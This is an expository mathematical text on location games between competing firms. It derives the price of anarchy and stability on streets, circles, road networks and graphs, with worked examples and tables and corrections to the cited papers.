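In equilibrium, no half-interval is longer than 1/n. The n market shares add up to 1, so at least one firm earns 1/n or less, and that firm would gain by moving into a longer half-interval. If the half-interval runs to the end of the street, the firm can move just inside it and take almost all of it. If it runs to the midpoint between two firms, the gap between them is longer than 2/n, and a firm that moves into the gap earns half its length, which is more than 1/n.

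The next step is to find the highest social cost that this limit allows. Take two half-intervals of lengths a and b, with a at least as large as b, and transfer a length d from the shorter to the longer. The sum of their squares rises by

(a + d)² + (b − d)² − a² − b² = 2d(a − b) + 2d²,

so making the lengths more unequal always raises the cost. In the language of majorization, each transfer produces a list that majorizes the one before. The transfers can continue until n half-intervals have the maximum length of 1/n and the other n have length zero. That list majorizes every other list that respects the limit, so no equilibrium can cost more than

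n × (1/n)²/2 = 1/(2n).

The optimum costs 1/(4n), so the price of anarchy is at most 2.

With six firms, such transfers turn the best equilibrium into the worst by shrinking two of its eight half-intervals of 1/8 to zero and lengthening the other six to 1/6.

The bound can be proved more quickly without majorization. If no length exceeds 1/n, the square of each length is at most 1/n times the length, so the squares add up to at most 1/n. But majorization also identifies the worst layout, and it works for other kinds of travel cost. If the cost of a trip is the square of the distance, a half-interval of length L costs L³/3, and the same two layouts are still the worst equilibrium and the optimum for an even number of firms. Their costs are 1/(3n²) and 1/(12n²), so the price of anarchy is 4, compared with 2 when cost is proportional to distance.

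### Firms on a circle

Let a circular market, such as a ring road around a lake, have length 1, so that costs are comparable with those on the street. The planner spaces the n firms 1/n apart, at a cost of 1/(4n).

This evenly spaced layout is an equilibrium on the circle, unlike on the street, because there are no end firms that can move toward a neighbour while keeping the captive consumers behind them. Each firm earns 1/n and still earns 1/n if it moves anywhere between its two neighbours. It would earn 1/(2n) by moving into another gap, 3/(4n) by joining a neighbour at its point, and 1/(2n) by joining any other firm. Since no move is profitable, the price of stability is 1 for every n.

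The circle also has bad equilibria. If n is even, the firms can form n/2 equally spaced pairs, and each firm again earns 1/n. The gaps between pairs are 2/n long, so a firm that moves into a gap still earns 1/n, and one that joins another pair earns only 2/(3n). All the positive half-intervals have length 1/n, so this layout reaches the bound and the price of anarchy is exactly 2.

If n is odd, the firms can form at most (n − 1)/2 pairs, so at most n − 1 half-intervals have length zero and at least n + 1 are positive. Fournier and Scarsini conclude that the worst equilibrium has n + 1 half-intervals of length 1/(n + 1). Counting the zero-length half-intervals is not enough to prove this, because the count also allows n − 1 half-intervals of length 1/n and two of length 1/(2n), which would give a higher social cost. The proof also needs to show that no half-interval is longer than 1/(n + 1),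 but it omits this step.

To supply it, list the n gaps between neighbouring firms in order around the circle, counting the gap inside a pair as zero, and let G be the longest. In equilibrium, each firm earns half the sum of the gaps on its two sides. A firm could earn G/2 by moving into the longest gap, so any two adjacent gaps must add up to at least G. Now set the longest gap aside. The other n − 1 gaps are even in number, so they divide into (n − 1)/2 adjacent couples, each with a total length of at least G. The circle has length 1, so

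1 ≥ G + G(n − 1)/2 = G(n + 1)/2.

The longest half-interval, G/2, is therefore at most 1/(n + 1). The worst cost is 1/(2(n + 1)), and the price of anarchy is 2n/(n + 1).

### From the circle to the street

If the ends of the line are joined to form a circle, every equilibrium on the line becomes an equilibrium on the circle. The outermost pairs of firms are each a distance h from the nearest end, so the gap between them on the circle is 2h, with its midpoint where the ends meet, and every consumer's journey stays the same. The social cost of the worst equilibrium on the line therefore cannot exceed that of the worst equilibrium on the circle.

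One can also go the other way and cut a circle at the midpoint of a gap between two pairs. The worst layouts on the circle have such a gap when n is 4 or more. With two firms, the only gap runs from the pair all the way around to itself, and cutting it in the middle puts both firms at the centre of the street. So the price of anarchy on the street is the same as on the circle:

- 2 if n is even;
- 2n/(n + 1) if n is odd and at least 5.

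With three firms, the circle has a price of anarchy of 1.5, but the street has no equilibrium, so neither ratio exists there. The worst equilibrium on the circle has a pair of firms at one point and a single firm opposite. Because it has only one pair, there is no gap between two pairs where one could cut the circle to get a street equilibrium.

The equally spaced layout has no pairs at all, so it does not carry over to the street either. For n of at least 4, every street equilibrium has a pair near each end, and the two pairs account for four half-intervals of length zero. The cost is lowest when the remaining 2n − 4 half-intervals are equal, at 1/(2n − 4) each. This puts pairs at 1/(2n − 4) from each end and single firms at equal distances between them. Each paired firm earns 1/(2n − 4), each single firm earns twice that, and no gap is long enough to attract a paired firm, so the layout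 is an equilibrium. Its cost is 1/(4(n − 2)), and

price of stability = n/(n − 2).

The formula does not apply to two firms, because the same pair is then nearest to both ends and only two half-intervals have length zero.

Both versions of the paper misprint the worst cost for odd n as n/(2(n + 1)). With five firms this would be 5/12, more than the cost of 1/4 with a single shop at the centre. The correct value is 1/(2(n + 1)), which agrees with the price of anarchy that Fournier and Scarsini state.

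| Firms on the street | Optimal cost | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/12 | none | none | none | none |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1/20 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 1/24 | 1/16 | 1/12 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 1/28 | 1/20 | 1/16 | 1.4 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 1/32 | 1/24 | 1/16 | 1.33 | 2 |
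| 20 | 1/80 | 1/72 | 1/40 | 1.11 | 2 |
| 21 | 1/84 | 1/76 | 1/44 | 1.11 | 1.91 |

The rows for four and five firms provide a check on the two formulas, which come from different arguments. Each of these games has only one equilibrium, so the formulas must agree there, and they do. They differ for all larger n.

With six or more firms, every ratio between the two extremes also occurs. Fournier and Scarsini proved in 2014 that the equilibria form a convex set. If we number the firms from left to right in each of two equilibria, moving every firm the same fraction of the way from its location in the first to its location in the second gives another equilibrium. The cost changes continuously as the firms move, so it takes every value between the costs of the two equilibria.

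### Why the two ratios separate

In both the best and the worst equilibrium, the n firms occupy the sites a planner would choose for a smaller number of firms. The cost with m evenly spaced sites is 1/(4m), and the optimal cost with n firms is 1/(4n), so the ratio is n/m.

In the best equilibrium, m is n − 2, because only the firms at the two ends have to pair up, which makes two firms redundant whatever the value of n. These two redundant firms add 50 per cent to consumers' travel when n is 6, but only 11 per cent when n is 20. In the worst equilibrium, firms are paired along the whole street, so the number of redundant firms grows in proportion to n and the ratio does not fall.

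The ratio is lower when the number of firms is odd because one firm has a site to itself. If another firm enters, it can pair up with that firm. Going from five firms to six leaves the worst cost at 1/12 but lowers the optimum from 1/20 to 1/24, so the ratio rises from 1.67 to 2. A single unpaired firm matters less as n grows, so the ratio for odd n approaches 2.

Even when the ratio is constant, the loss in metres shrinks as the number of firms grows. On a street one kilometre long, the average consumer walks 125 metres further in the worst equilibrium than in the optimum when there are two firms, but only 12.5 metres further when there are 20. Extra firms can also offset the lack of a planner. In the worst equilibrium with 2n firms, the average distance is 1/(4n) of the street's length, the same as in the planner's layout with n firms. In the best equilibrium, n + 2 firms are enough to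 match this average.

### When consumers are not spread evenly

Anshelevich and colleagues note that most work on these games assumes that consumers are evenly spread. Without this assumption, the bound of 2 can fail even with two firms.

Bhaskar and Pyne recall that two firms both locate at the median, the point with half the consumers on each side. The median is also the best site for a single shop, so the second firm still saves consumers no travel. How much it could save them elsewhere depends on where they live. Suppose 45 per cent of consumers live in a town on the first tenth of the street, 45 per cent in a town on the last tenth and the rest in between, spread evenly within each part. Both firms locate at 1/2, and the average journey is 0.425. A planner would put one firm in each town, at 1/18 and 17/18, and cut the average journey to about 0.047. The price of anarchy is therefore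 9, and it grows without limit as the towns shrink and the stretch between them empties. The proof for evenly spread consumers fails here because it uses length to measure both how many consumers a firm serves and how far they travel.

The ratio can be below 2 if consumers live mostly near the centre. For example, it is about 1.71 when the density of consumers rises linearly from zero at each end to a peak at 1/2.

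With more than two firms, there is often no equilibrium to evaluate. As described earlier, a slight slope in the density removes every equilibrium with three or more firms. *Nearly Tight Bounds on Approximate Equilibria in Spatial Competition on the Line* (Bhaskar and Pyne, 2024) also cites Eaton and Lipsey's rule that, with four or more firms, no equilibrium exists if there are more than twice as many firms as peaks in the density. A bell-shaped population, which has one peak, therefore has an equilibrium only with two firms.

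For four firms, Fournier proves that the only possible equilibrium has one pair at the first quartile of consumers and one at the third, and that the median must lie halfway between them. This condition is not sufficient, although he says it is. The density with a peak at 1/2 meets it, with quartiles at about 0.354 and 0.646, and each firm earns 0.25. But a firm that moved to 1/2 would serve everyone from 0.427 to 0.573, a share of 0.271, so it would gain by leaving its pair. This agrees with the rule about peaks. In the example with two towns, few people live in the middle, so no firm gains by moving there, and pairs at 1/18 and 17/18 are an equilibrium.

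Bhaskar and Pyne's later paper gives an algorithm that decides whether an equilibrium exists for a particular population when the firms choose from a finite list of sites. Its running time grows only polynomially with the number of sites.

### Layouts that are nearly stable

Where no equilibrium exists, one can look for an ε-equilibrium, which Bhaskar and Pyne (2024) define as a layout in which no firm can gain more than ε in market share by moving. They assume that firms may be very close together but not at the same point.

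With three firms, ε is at least 1/12 for every distribution of consumers. Suppose no firm can gain more than ε by moving. The middle firm then serves at most ε on each side, because otherwise an outer firm could move next to it and take that side. So the middle firm earns at most 2ε, and it could earn at most 3ε anywhere else. By moving right next to an outer firm, it could capture either the stretch behind that firm or the nearer half of the stretch between the two outer firms. The four stretches it could capture this way contain all the consumers, and each holds at most 3ε, so 12ε is at least 1.

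Placing n firms at the points that divide consumers into n + 1 equal groups always achieves an ε of 1/(n + 1). This is close to the best possible guarantee, because some distributions allow no ε below 1/(n + 3).

This is a weak kind of stability because the average firm's share is only 1/n. With 20 firms, a firm with an average share of 5 per cent might still be able to gain almost another 5 per cent of the market. Fournier points out that almost any layout passes such a test when there are many firms, since all the shares are small. He therefore also uses a stricter test, in which no firm can increase its share by more than a given fraction of that share. He proves that a layout that passes this test exists once there are enough firms, provided the density is never zero and does not change too abruptly. For a density that rises steadily from 0.95 to 1.05 along the street, his formula guarantees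 a layout in which no firm can increase its share by more than 10 per cent if there are more than 66 firms. These results do not bound how far consumers travel in the nearly stable layouts.

### Consumers at a few points

If all consumers live at a finite number of points, such as villages along a road, the planner can reduce travel to zero by putting a firm in each village, so the ratios have a zero denominator. Suppose 50 per cent of consumers live at 0, 30 per cent at 1/2 and 20 per cent at 1. With three firms, two at 0 and one at 1/2 is an equilibrium. The firms at 0 earn 0.25 each, and either would earn 0.2 by moving to the empty village. Consumers at 1 must travel to 1/2, although there are enough firms to put one in every village.

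Adding more firms solves this problem. Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* that, with enough firms, every pure equilibrium has a firm at each consumer location and none anywhere else. The proportion of firms at each location also approaches the proportion of consumers there, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of firms. With ten firms, placing five, three and two in the three villages is an equilibrium in which every firm earns 0.1 and nobody travels. This is as good as the planner's layout, but the ratio of their travel costs is 0/0, which is undefined.

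## Does the bound of two hold on road networks?

On a road network, a firm at a junction can serve several roads at once. Fournier and Scarsini proved that on any fixed network, the bound of 2 on the price of anarchy holds in the limit as the number of firms grows, and the price of stability tends to 1. With a given number of firms, both ratios can be above 2, and with only two firms, neither ratio has an upper limit across all networks.

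In their model, consumers are spread evenly along all the roads, and firms can locate anywhere on them. A junction is a point where three or more roads meet, and a dead end is the end of a road that meets no other road. A half-interval is now the stretch of road that a location serves in one direction, so a location at a junction of five roads has five half-intervals. Networks also allow a new kind of tie. If a side road starts exactly halfway between two firms, everyone on it is equally far from both, and the firms split these consumers equally.

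### How many firms guarantee an equilibrium

Let R be the number of roads. Fournier and Scarsini proved that an equilibrium exists whenever the number of firms is at least

3R + the sum over all roads of 5 × (length of the road)/(length of the shortest road), with each term rounded up.

For ten roads of equal length, this threshold is 80. If one of the ten is a tenth as long as the others, the threshold rises to 485, because the formula depends on each road's length relative to the shortest. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For three equal roads that meet at a point, the threshold is 24, but equilibria exist whenever there are at least 8 firms.

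Above the threshold, every equilibrium has a firm at each junction. If a junction were empty, the nearest firm could move a small distance d toward it. The firm would lose d/2 in consumers behind it but gain d/2 on each of the two or more other roads that meet there.

The proof constructs an equilibrium by putting as many firms at each junction as there are roads meeting there, adding pairs of firms near the junctions and dead ends, and spacing single firms along the rest of each road. As on the street, all firms in the full locations earn the same amount, h, and no gap is longer than 2h. A smaller h makes room for more firms, but their number can rise by more than one at a time. With three roads of length 1, the construction always uses a multiple of three firms, because all three roads gain a firm at the same value of h.

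To reach the numbers in between, Fournier and Scarsini start with slightly too many firms and remove some. For 25 firms on the three roads, they start with 27 and remove two. Each road has a pair from which one firm can safely be removed. The remaining firm's share doubles from h to 2h, but no gap changes length, so no other firm has a new reason to move. On the street, for example, six firms can form pairs at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and removing one of the two at 1/2 leaves the five-firm equilibrium.

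Pálvölgyi's unpublished 2011 proof lacked this step. His procedure gave roads of equal length equal numbers of firms, so on a network of identical roads it worked only when the number of firms was a multiple of the number of roads.

Fournier later allowed an uneven spread of consumers on a network, but his existence result is for layouts that are only nearly stable.

### Why the limit is two

Let Λ be the total length of the roads. The majorization argument for the street, with Λ in place of 1, shows that the social cost of any equilibrium is at most Λ²/(2n).

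The planner's lowest possible cost depends on the junctions. Suppose the planner receives a free firm at every junction in addition to the usual n, which can only reduce travel. If m of the n firms stand along a road between two junctions, that road has 2m + 2 half-intervals, because the firms at its two ends each serve one. A road from a junction to a dead end has 2m + 1. With J roads between junctions and D roads to dead ends, the network therefore has at most 2n + 2J + D half-intervals. The cost is lowest if they are all equal, so the planner's cost is at least Λ²/(2(2n + 2J + D)). Dividing the two costs gives

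price of anarchy ≤ 2 + (2J + D)/n.

The extra term comes from the additional half-intervals that firms at junctions can serve. Their number depends only on the map, so the term shrinks to zero as the number of firms, n, grows. In a town with 50 roads between junctions and 20 dead-end roads, all equally long, the bound is 2.12 with 1,000 firms and 2.012 with 10,000. A single street has no junctions, so the formula gives exactly 2.

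For the price of stability, Fournier and Scarsini use the equilibrium they constructed. It has only a limited number of crowded sites on each road, so with many firms, almost all of them stand alone at nearly equal distances, as a planner would want. One can also calculate a bound for a finite number of firms from their construction. No half-interval is longer than h, and h is at most Λ/(2(n − 4R)), so above the threshold

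price of stability ≤ (2n + 2J + D)/(2n − 8R).

For the same town, this gives 1.47 with 1,000 firms and 1.035 with 10,000.

### Stars with a ratio above two

Fournier and Scarsini show that the price of anarchy can exceed 2 on a star, a network in which several roads of length 1 run from a centre to dead ends. With three roads and 21 firms, the worst equilibrium has three firms at the centre and three pairs on each road, at distances 2/7, 4/7 and 6/7 from the centre. This divides the network into 21 segments of length 1/7, each with all its consumers travelling to the same end, so the social cost is 21 × (1/49)/2 = 3/14, or about 0.214.

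A planner needs only one firm at the centre to serve all three roads. Suppose the planner spaces the others evenly along each road, with seven on each of two roads and six on the third. Two roads then have 15 equal half-intervals each and the third has 13, so the cost is 1/15 + 1/26, or about 0.105. The price of anarchy is therefore at least 2.04. The same calculation gives a value above 2 for every n of the form 3(2b + 1), where b is the number of pairs on each road.

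With 19 firms, the price of anarchy is 13/7, or about 1.86, which is below 2. The worst equilibrium has the same occupied sites and the same cost of 3/14 as before, but with two firms at the centre instead of three, and one firm instead of two at one of the road sites. The planner puts one firm at the centre and six on each road, which gives 39 half-intervals of length 1/13 and a cost of 3/26. On this star, the ratio tends to 2, but it is above 2 for infinitely many n and below 2 for infinitely many others.

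The excess over 2 is small in these examples, but it can be much larger when a star has many roads. Fournier and Scarsini prove that on a star with k roads, where k is at least 3, a game with 2 to k firms has only one equilibrium, with all firms at the centre. With k firms, each earns 1, the length of one road, and would earn less by moving out along a road. Fournier and Scarsini do not calculate the ratios for this case, but the ratios follow from their result.

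The average consumer travels 1/2 in equilibrium, so the cost is k/2. Now leave one firm at the centre and put one at distance 2/3 on each of k − 1 roads. Each of these roads has three half-intervals of 1/3 and costs 1/6, and the remaining road costs 1/2, for a total of (k + 2)/6. Since there is only one equilibrium, both ratios are at least

(k/2) / ((k + 2)/6) = 3k/(k + 2).

This ratio is 1.8 for three roads, 2 for four and 2.5 for ten, and it approaches 3 as k grows. It cannot exceed 3, because a planner with k firms would have a cost of at least k/6 even with an extra firm at the centre. The general formula also gives 2 + k/k = 3, so its extra term is necessary for networks like this one.

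With slightly more firms, the star has no equilibrium. When k + 1 firms share the centre, each earns less than 1 and would gain by moving a short way along a road. But in any equilibrium with a firm on a road, every road must have a pair of firms near its end. Unless there are enough firms to occupy more sites, these pairs stand at distance 2/3 from the centre and each of their firms earns 1/3. Firms at the centre serve k/3 in total, so a paired firm would gain by moving there if it would share with fewer than k − 1 others. An equilibrium therefore needs 2k firms on the roads and at least k − 1 at the centre. Fournier and Scarsini conclude that none exists when k < n < 3k − 1. There is one equilibrium for n = 3k − 1, one for n = 3k, and infinitely many for any larger n.

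The table gives the results for ten roads. The planner's costs are for layouts with one firm at the centre and the others spread over the roads as evenly as possible, so the true ratios are at least as high as those listed.

| Firms on a ten-road star | Equilibrium cost | Cost a planner can achieve | Both ratios are at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4.67 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.67 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
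| 11 to 28 | none | – | undefined |
| 30 | 1.67 | 0.74 | 2.24 |

With only two firms, locating both at the centre is nearly as good for consumers as the best arrangement, because moving one firm elsewhere could serve only one of the ten roads much better. With ten firms, a planner could serve nearly all the roads better, but in equilibrium all ten firms still locate at the centre.

### Two firms on a network

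*The Competitive Facility Location Problem in a Duopoly* (Gur, Saban and Stier-Moses, 2011) studies two firms on a graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by links of length 1. Consumers live at the vertices, and the firms may locate only there. The number of consumers can vary by vertex. The social cost is again the total distance from consumers to their nearest firm.

On a tree, which is a network without loops, an equilibrium always exists. Both firms choose a median, a vertex that would minimise total travel if there were only one shop. Eiselt and Laporte proved this in 1991, extending Hotelling's result for the street. As on the street, a second firm at the same median saves consumers no travel, so the price of anarchy measures how much travel a planner could save by opening a second shop in the best place.

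That saving has no general limit. Gur and colleagues give an example with two clusters, each with about k² vertices around a hub, joined by a path of about 2k links. Both firms locate in the middle of the path, so most consumers travel about k links instead of the one link they would travel if each hub had a firm. The price of anarchy therefore grows in proportion to k.

The same happens when consumers live along the roads, as in Fournier and Scarsini's model. Suppose two hubs are 20 km apart on a connecting road, and each has 100 dead-end roads of 1 km. Two firms both locate halfway between the hubs, because that is the only site that guarantees a firm half the consumers. The average journey is 10 km, while placing one firm at each hub would reduce it to 0.91 km, so both ratios are at least 11. The limit of 2 still holds, because it applies as the number of firms grows on a fixed network.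 For this network, the existence threshold is 1,703 firms.

Loops complicate the game because they can remove the equilibrium. On a ring of six vertices that alternate between 1 and 100 consumers, two firms have no equilibrium, because whichever vertex one firm chooses, the other can win more than half the consumers. Raising one of the 100s to 200 creates an equilibrium with both firms at that vertex.

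Gur and colleagues prove that the worst ratios nevertheless occur on trees, at least among networks whose central part is a single vertex or a single loop. On these networks, any equilibrium has both firms at medians. Once a planner has chosen two sites, consumers' shortest routes to them leave at least one link of any loop unused. Closing that link does not affect the planner's cost, but in equilibrium it can only lengthen journeys to a single shop, so the cost of the worst equilibrium cannot fall. Repeating this until no loops remain produces a tree whose ratio is at least as high as the original network's. Traffic networks can behave differently, because closing a road sometimes shortens every driver's journey, an effect known as Braess's paradox.

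For a tree with V vertices, Gur and colleagues bound the price of anarchy by

4δ(V − 1)(d + 1) / ((d − 1)(d + 3)).

Here d is the diameter, the largest distance between any two vertices, and must be more than 1. The number δ is the largest demand at any vertex divided by the smallest. The bound also applies to the networks with a central loop. It rises with the number of vertices and with δ, and examples confirm that unequal demand can make consumers travel much farther than necessary. On a line of five villages with 100 consumers at each end and one in each village between, both firms choose the middle and consumers travel 402 links in total. They would travel only 4 if there were one firm at each end.

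The bound is less informative about diameter. Gur and colleagues use it to conclude that a larger diameter makes equilibria less efficient, but for a fixed number of vertices the formula falls as d rises. For a star with ten vertices and equal demand, it gives 21.6. The actual ratio is 1.125, because both firms stand at the hub and a planner could save only one link of travel by moving one of them to another vertex. A star with V vertices has a ratio of 1 + 1/(V − 2). Their recommendation to build compact networks is better supported by a separate argument, that a star minimises the equilibrium cost because every consumer who does not live at the hub travels just one link.

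On a line of villages with equal demand, the price of anarchy is at most 9/4, which occurs with six villages. If both firms stand in the third village, consumers travel 9 links in total, compared with a minimum of 4 when the firms stand in the second and fifth. The fourth village is also a median, and one firm in each of the two central villages is another equilibrium, with a total of 6. The price of stability is therefore 1.5, compared with 2 on a continuous street.

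### More firms on the vertices of a graph

Computer scientists call the game with any number of firms on vertices a Voronoi game, after the Voronoi diagram, which divides a space according to the nearest of several points. In *Voronoi Games on Cycle Graphs*, Mavronicolas, Monien and colleagues (2008) study the game on rings with one consumer per vertex, using total travel as the social cost. They prove that, in the worst case over all rings and numbers of firms, the price of anarchy is 9/4 and the price of stability is 1.

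On a ring of six vertices with two firms, the price of anarchy is 9/4, which exceeds the bound of two. Each firm serves half the consumers wherever the two are located, so every layout is an equilibrium. If the firms share a vertex, consumers' distances to them are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, which total 9. The total falls to its minimum of 4 when the firms are at opposite vertices.

The continuous circle has a price of anarchy of only 2 because its consumers live at every point. On a circle of length 6 with two firms, consumers travel a total of 9 in the worst equilibrium, as they do on the ring, and 4.5 at the optimum. On the ring, each of the planner's firms serves three vertices and stands on the middle one, so its consumers travel a total of 2, compared with 2.25 for each firm on the circle.

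The ring also lacks an equilibrium for some numbers of firms, unlike the circle. Mavronicolas and colleagues prove that one exists only if there are at most two-thirds as many firms as vertices, or at least as many firms as vertices. With 12 vertices, there is no equilibrium for 9, 10 or 11 firms.

Dürr and Nguyen Kim's *Nash equilibria in Voronoi games on graphs* (2018, first presented in 2007) considers graphs of any shape and compares the worst equilibrium with the best one instead of with the optimum. They call the ratio of the two costs the social cost discrepancy. They argue that the optimum can be an unfair standard, since selfish players may be unable to reach it. In a single game, the discrepancy is the price of anarchy divided by the price of stability, so for six firms on the street it is 2/1.5 = 4/3. But they point out that this formula can fail for a class of games, because the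 highest price of anarchy and the highest price of stability may occur in different games.

"Nash Equilibria in Voronoi Games on Graphs" proves bounds on the discrepancy, which is the ratio of total travel in the worst equilibrium to that in the best. With k firms on a connected graph of n vertices, the largest possible discrepancy is at least of order √(n/k) and at most of order √(kn). The lower bound comes from a graph with two equilibria. In the better one, each firm is about one link from a cluster of a² consumers, and in the worse one it is about a links away, so total travel is greater by a factor of order a. Each of the k firms has roughly a² vertices to itself, so n is about ka² and a is about √(n/k).

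The optimum's social cost is no higher than the best equilibrium's, so the price of anarchy is at least as large as the discrepancy. Like the discrepancy, the price of anarchy therefore has no general bound when a fixed number of firms compete on ever larger graphs. The upper bound on the discrepancy does not limit the price of anarchy, because every equilibrium may have a social cost far above the optimum. The network with two hubs 20 km apart has only one equilibrium, so its discrepancy is 1, but its price of anarchy is at least 11.

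Deciding whether a graph has an equilibrium can be hard. Dürr and Nguyen Kim give a graph with nine vertices on which two firms have no equilibrium, because either firm can always win at least five consumers by moving. They also prove that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete when the number of firms can vary, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the graph. When the number of firms is fixed, checking every layout takes only polynomial time.

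## Which locations are equilibria when consumers prefer popular firms?

When consumers prefer popular firms, the equilibria depend on how each firm expects consumers to react if it moves. Fournier and Schröder proved that two optimistic firms have no equilibrium, two neutral firms have at most one, in which both locate at the centre, and two pessimistic firms have infinitely many.

Their model adds one term to the street. A consumer at v who buys from firm i gets a utility of

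θ + a·sᵢ − |v − xᵢ|,

where θ is the value of the purchase, xᵢ is the firm's location and sᵢ is its market share. The popularity weight a is between 0 and 1. If a is 1/2, a firm that serves everyone can be half a street further away than a firm that serves nobody and still be equally attractive.

Consumers may care about popularity because they take it as a sign of quality or because they want to conform. The model also describes two candidates choosing platforms between left and right when voters see opinion polls and like to be on the winning side. In the shopping-mall model of Anshelevich and colleagues, consumers prefer sites with many firms rather than firms with many customers, so they don't need to predict what other consumers will do.

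### How one pair of locations can have five outcomes

Market shares and consumers' choices depend on each other. Every pair of locations has at least one market equilibrium, a division of consumers in which nobody wants to switch firms.

Suppose x₁ is to the left of x₂, and let D be the distance between the firms. If everyone buys from firm 2, it has a popularity advantage of a. The consumers most tempted to switch are those to the left of firm 1, who are closer to firm 1 by D. They stay with firm 2 if D is at most a, so either firm can serve the whole market when the firms are that close.

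If the firms are more than a distance *a* apart, no popularity advantage can outweigh the distance between them. Consumers to the left of firm 1 always use firm 1, and those to the right of firm 2 always use firm 2. The boundary between the two markets must therefore lie between the firms, and a consumer is indifferent at only one point there, so the market equilibrium is unique.

The table lists the possible outcomes when the distance between the firms is at most a. Its last column uses an example from Fournier and Schröder, with a = 1/2 and firms at 1/3 and 2/3.

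| What consumers prefer | Firm 1's share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers firm 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Those to the left of firm 1 are indifferent, the others prefer firm 2 | 1/2 − D/(2a) | 1/6 |
| Those on either side of a point between the firms prefer the firm on their side | (x₁ + x₂ − a)/(2(1 − a)) | 1/2 |
| Those to the right of firm 2 are indifferent, the others prefer firm 1 | 1/2 + D/(2a) | 5/6 |
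| Everyone prefers firm 1 | 1 | 1 |

We can check firm 1's share of 1/6 by looking at the consumer at 1/6. Firm 1 is 1/6 away and has a share of 1/6, so it offers θ + 1/12 − 1/6 = θ − 1/12. Firm 2 is 1/2 away and has a share of 5/6, so it offers θ + 5/12 − 1/2 = θ − 1/12. The consumer is indifferent, and so is everyone else between 0 and 1/3, because they all save the same distance of 1/3 by using firm 1. Half of them buy from firm 1 and half from firm 2. Consumers to the right of 1/3 save less distance and prefer firm 2, so nobody wants to switch.

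All five outcomes exist if the formula for the even-handed outcome, in which each firm keeps its own side, gives a point between the two firms. Otherwise there are only three. With a = 1/2 and firms at 0.1 and 0.3, for example, firm 1's share can be 0, 0.7 or 1. (In borderline cases, some of the outcomes coincide.)

Two firms at the same point no longer have to split their consumers equally. Each consumer is equally far from both firms, so distance doesn't affect the choice, and firm 1's share can be 0, 1/2 or 1.

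A lecture in *CSC200*, a University of Toronto computer science course, describes how consumers repeatedly adjust to the demand they observe. After a small disturbance, demand returns to a stable equilibrium but moves away from an unstable one, called a tipping point. In the example above, 1/6 is a tipping point. If firm 1's share were 0.1, firm 2's popularity advantage would be 0.4, more than the distance of 1/3, so everyone would choose firm 2. If firm 1's share were 0.2, the advantage would be only 0.3, so consumers near firm 1 would return to it, raising its share to 0.35, then 0.425, and eventually 1/2. Similarly, 5/6 is a tipping point, while 0, 1/2 and 1 are stable.

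### What a firm expects when it moves

A move to within a of the rival has several possible results, so the firm's payoff from moving is undefined until one specifies its beliefs. Fournier and Schröder consider three attitudes:

- An optimistic firm expects the market equilibrium that gives it the largest share.
- A neutral firm considers every market equilibrium equally likely and expects the average share.
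- A pessimistic firm expects the market equilibrium that gives it the smallest share.

An equilibrium now consists of two locations and a division of consumers between them. The division must be a market equilibrium, and neither firm can expect a larger share by moving.

Suppose the firms at 1/3 and 2/3 each serve half the market, with a still equal to 1/2, and firm 1 considers moving to 0.4. Its share there could be 0, 0.233, 0.567, 0.767 or 1. An optimistic firm expects 1 and a neutral firm expects 0.513, so both would move. A pessimistic firm expects 0 and stays.

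### Optimistic and neutral firms

Optimistic firms have no equilibrium because each expects to win the whole market by moving to any point within distance *a* of its rival.

Neutral firms behave much like firms on the ordinary street. When there are five market equilibria, a firm's share is 0 in one and 1 in another, and its shares at the two tipping points add up to 1. If m is its share in the even-handed outcome, its average share is (2 + m)/5, which depends on the firm's location only through m.

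A neutral firm can always expect a share of 1/2 by choosing the mirror image of its rival's location, so each firm's expected share must be 1/2 in equilibrium. If the rival is not at the centre, the firm can do better by moving slightly further inward than the mirror image, which raises m above 1/2. If the firms are more than a distance a apart, the same move raises the only possible share above 1/2. Both firms must therefore be at the centre.

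When a is at most 1/2, it is an equilibrium for both firms to locate at the centre, because a firm that leaves lowers m and expects less than half the market. When a is above 1/2, a firm can gain by moving from the centre to the end of the street. The even-handed outcome then disappears, and the moving firm's possible shares are 0, 1/2 + 1/(4a) and 1, which average 1/2 + 1/(12a). No other pair of locations can be an equilibrium, so none exists when a is above 1/2.

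The result for a above 1/2 relies on giving a tipping point the same weight as a stable outcome. With a = 0.6, a firm at the end of the street could have a share of 0, 0.917 or 1, and it expects the average, 0.639. But 0.917 is a tipping point, because if consumers initially expect the firm to have any smaller share, they all end up at its central rival. If firms instead weight each outcome by the range of starting shares that lead to it, a firm at the end of the street expects a share of only 0.083, and both firms locating at 1/2 is the only equilibrium for every a.

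However, the equal split at the centre is unstable. When both firms are at the same place, consumers choose between them only by popularity, so the slightest lead for one firm would bring it the whole market.

### Pessimistic firms

A pessimistic firm expects to lose every customer if it moves to a point within distance *a* of its rival, so it considers only points more than *a* away, where the market equilibrium is unique. The best of these are just over *a* from the rival, on whichever side of the rival has more of the street.

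Let d be the distance from the rival to the nearer end of the street. After the best such move, the rival keeps d/(1 − a) of the market, so the firm expects a share just under 1 − d/(1 − a). The firm stays if its current share is at least 1 − d/(1 − a). If this value is zero or less, the firm has no safe place to move and stays even if it has no customers.

Fournier and Schröder state the conditions separately for firms on the same side of the centre and on opposite sides. With d₁ and d₂ for the two firms' distances to their nearer ends, their cases combine into one condition:

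1 − d₂/(1 − a) ≤ s₁ ≤ d₁/(1 − a).

The locations and shares form an equilibrium exactly when s₁ meets this condition and is a market equilibrium.

No share can meet the condition unless d₁ + d₂ is at least 1 − a, so the firms' distances from the centre must add up to at most a, and the firms can be no more than a apart. If they were further apart, either could gain by moving closer to the other while staying more than a away from it. Moving inward by t would raise the firm's share by t/(2(1 − a)), compared with t/2 on the ordinary street, because the customers it wins make it more attractive to others.

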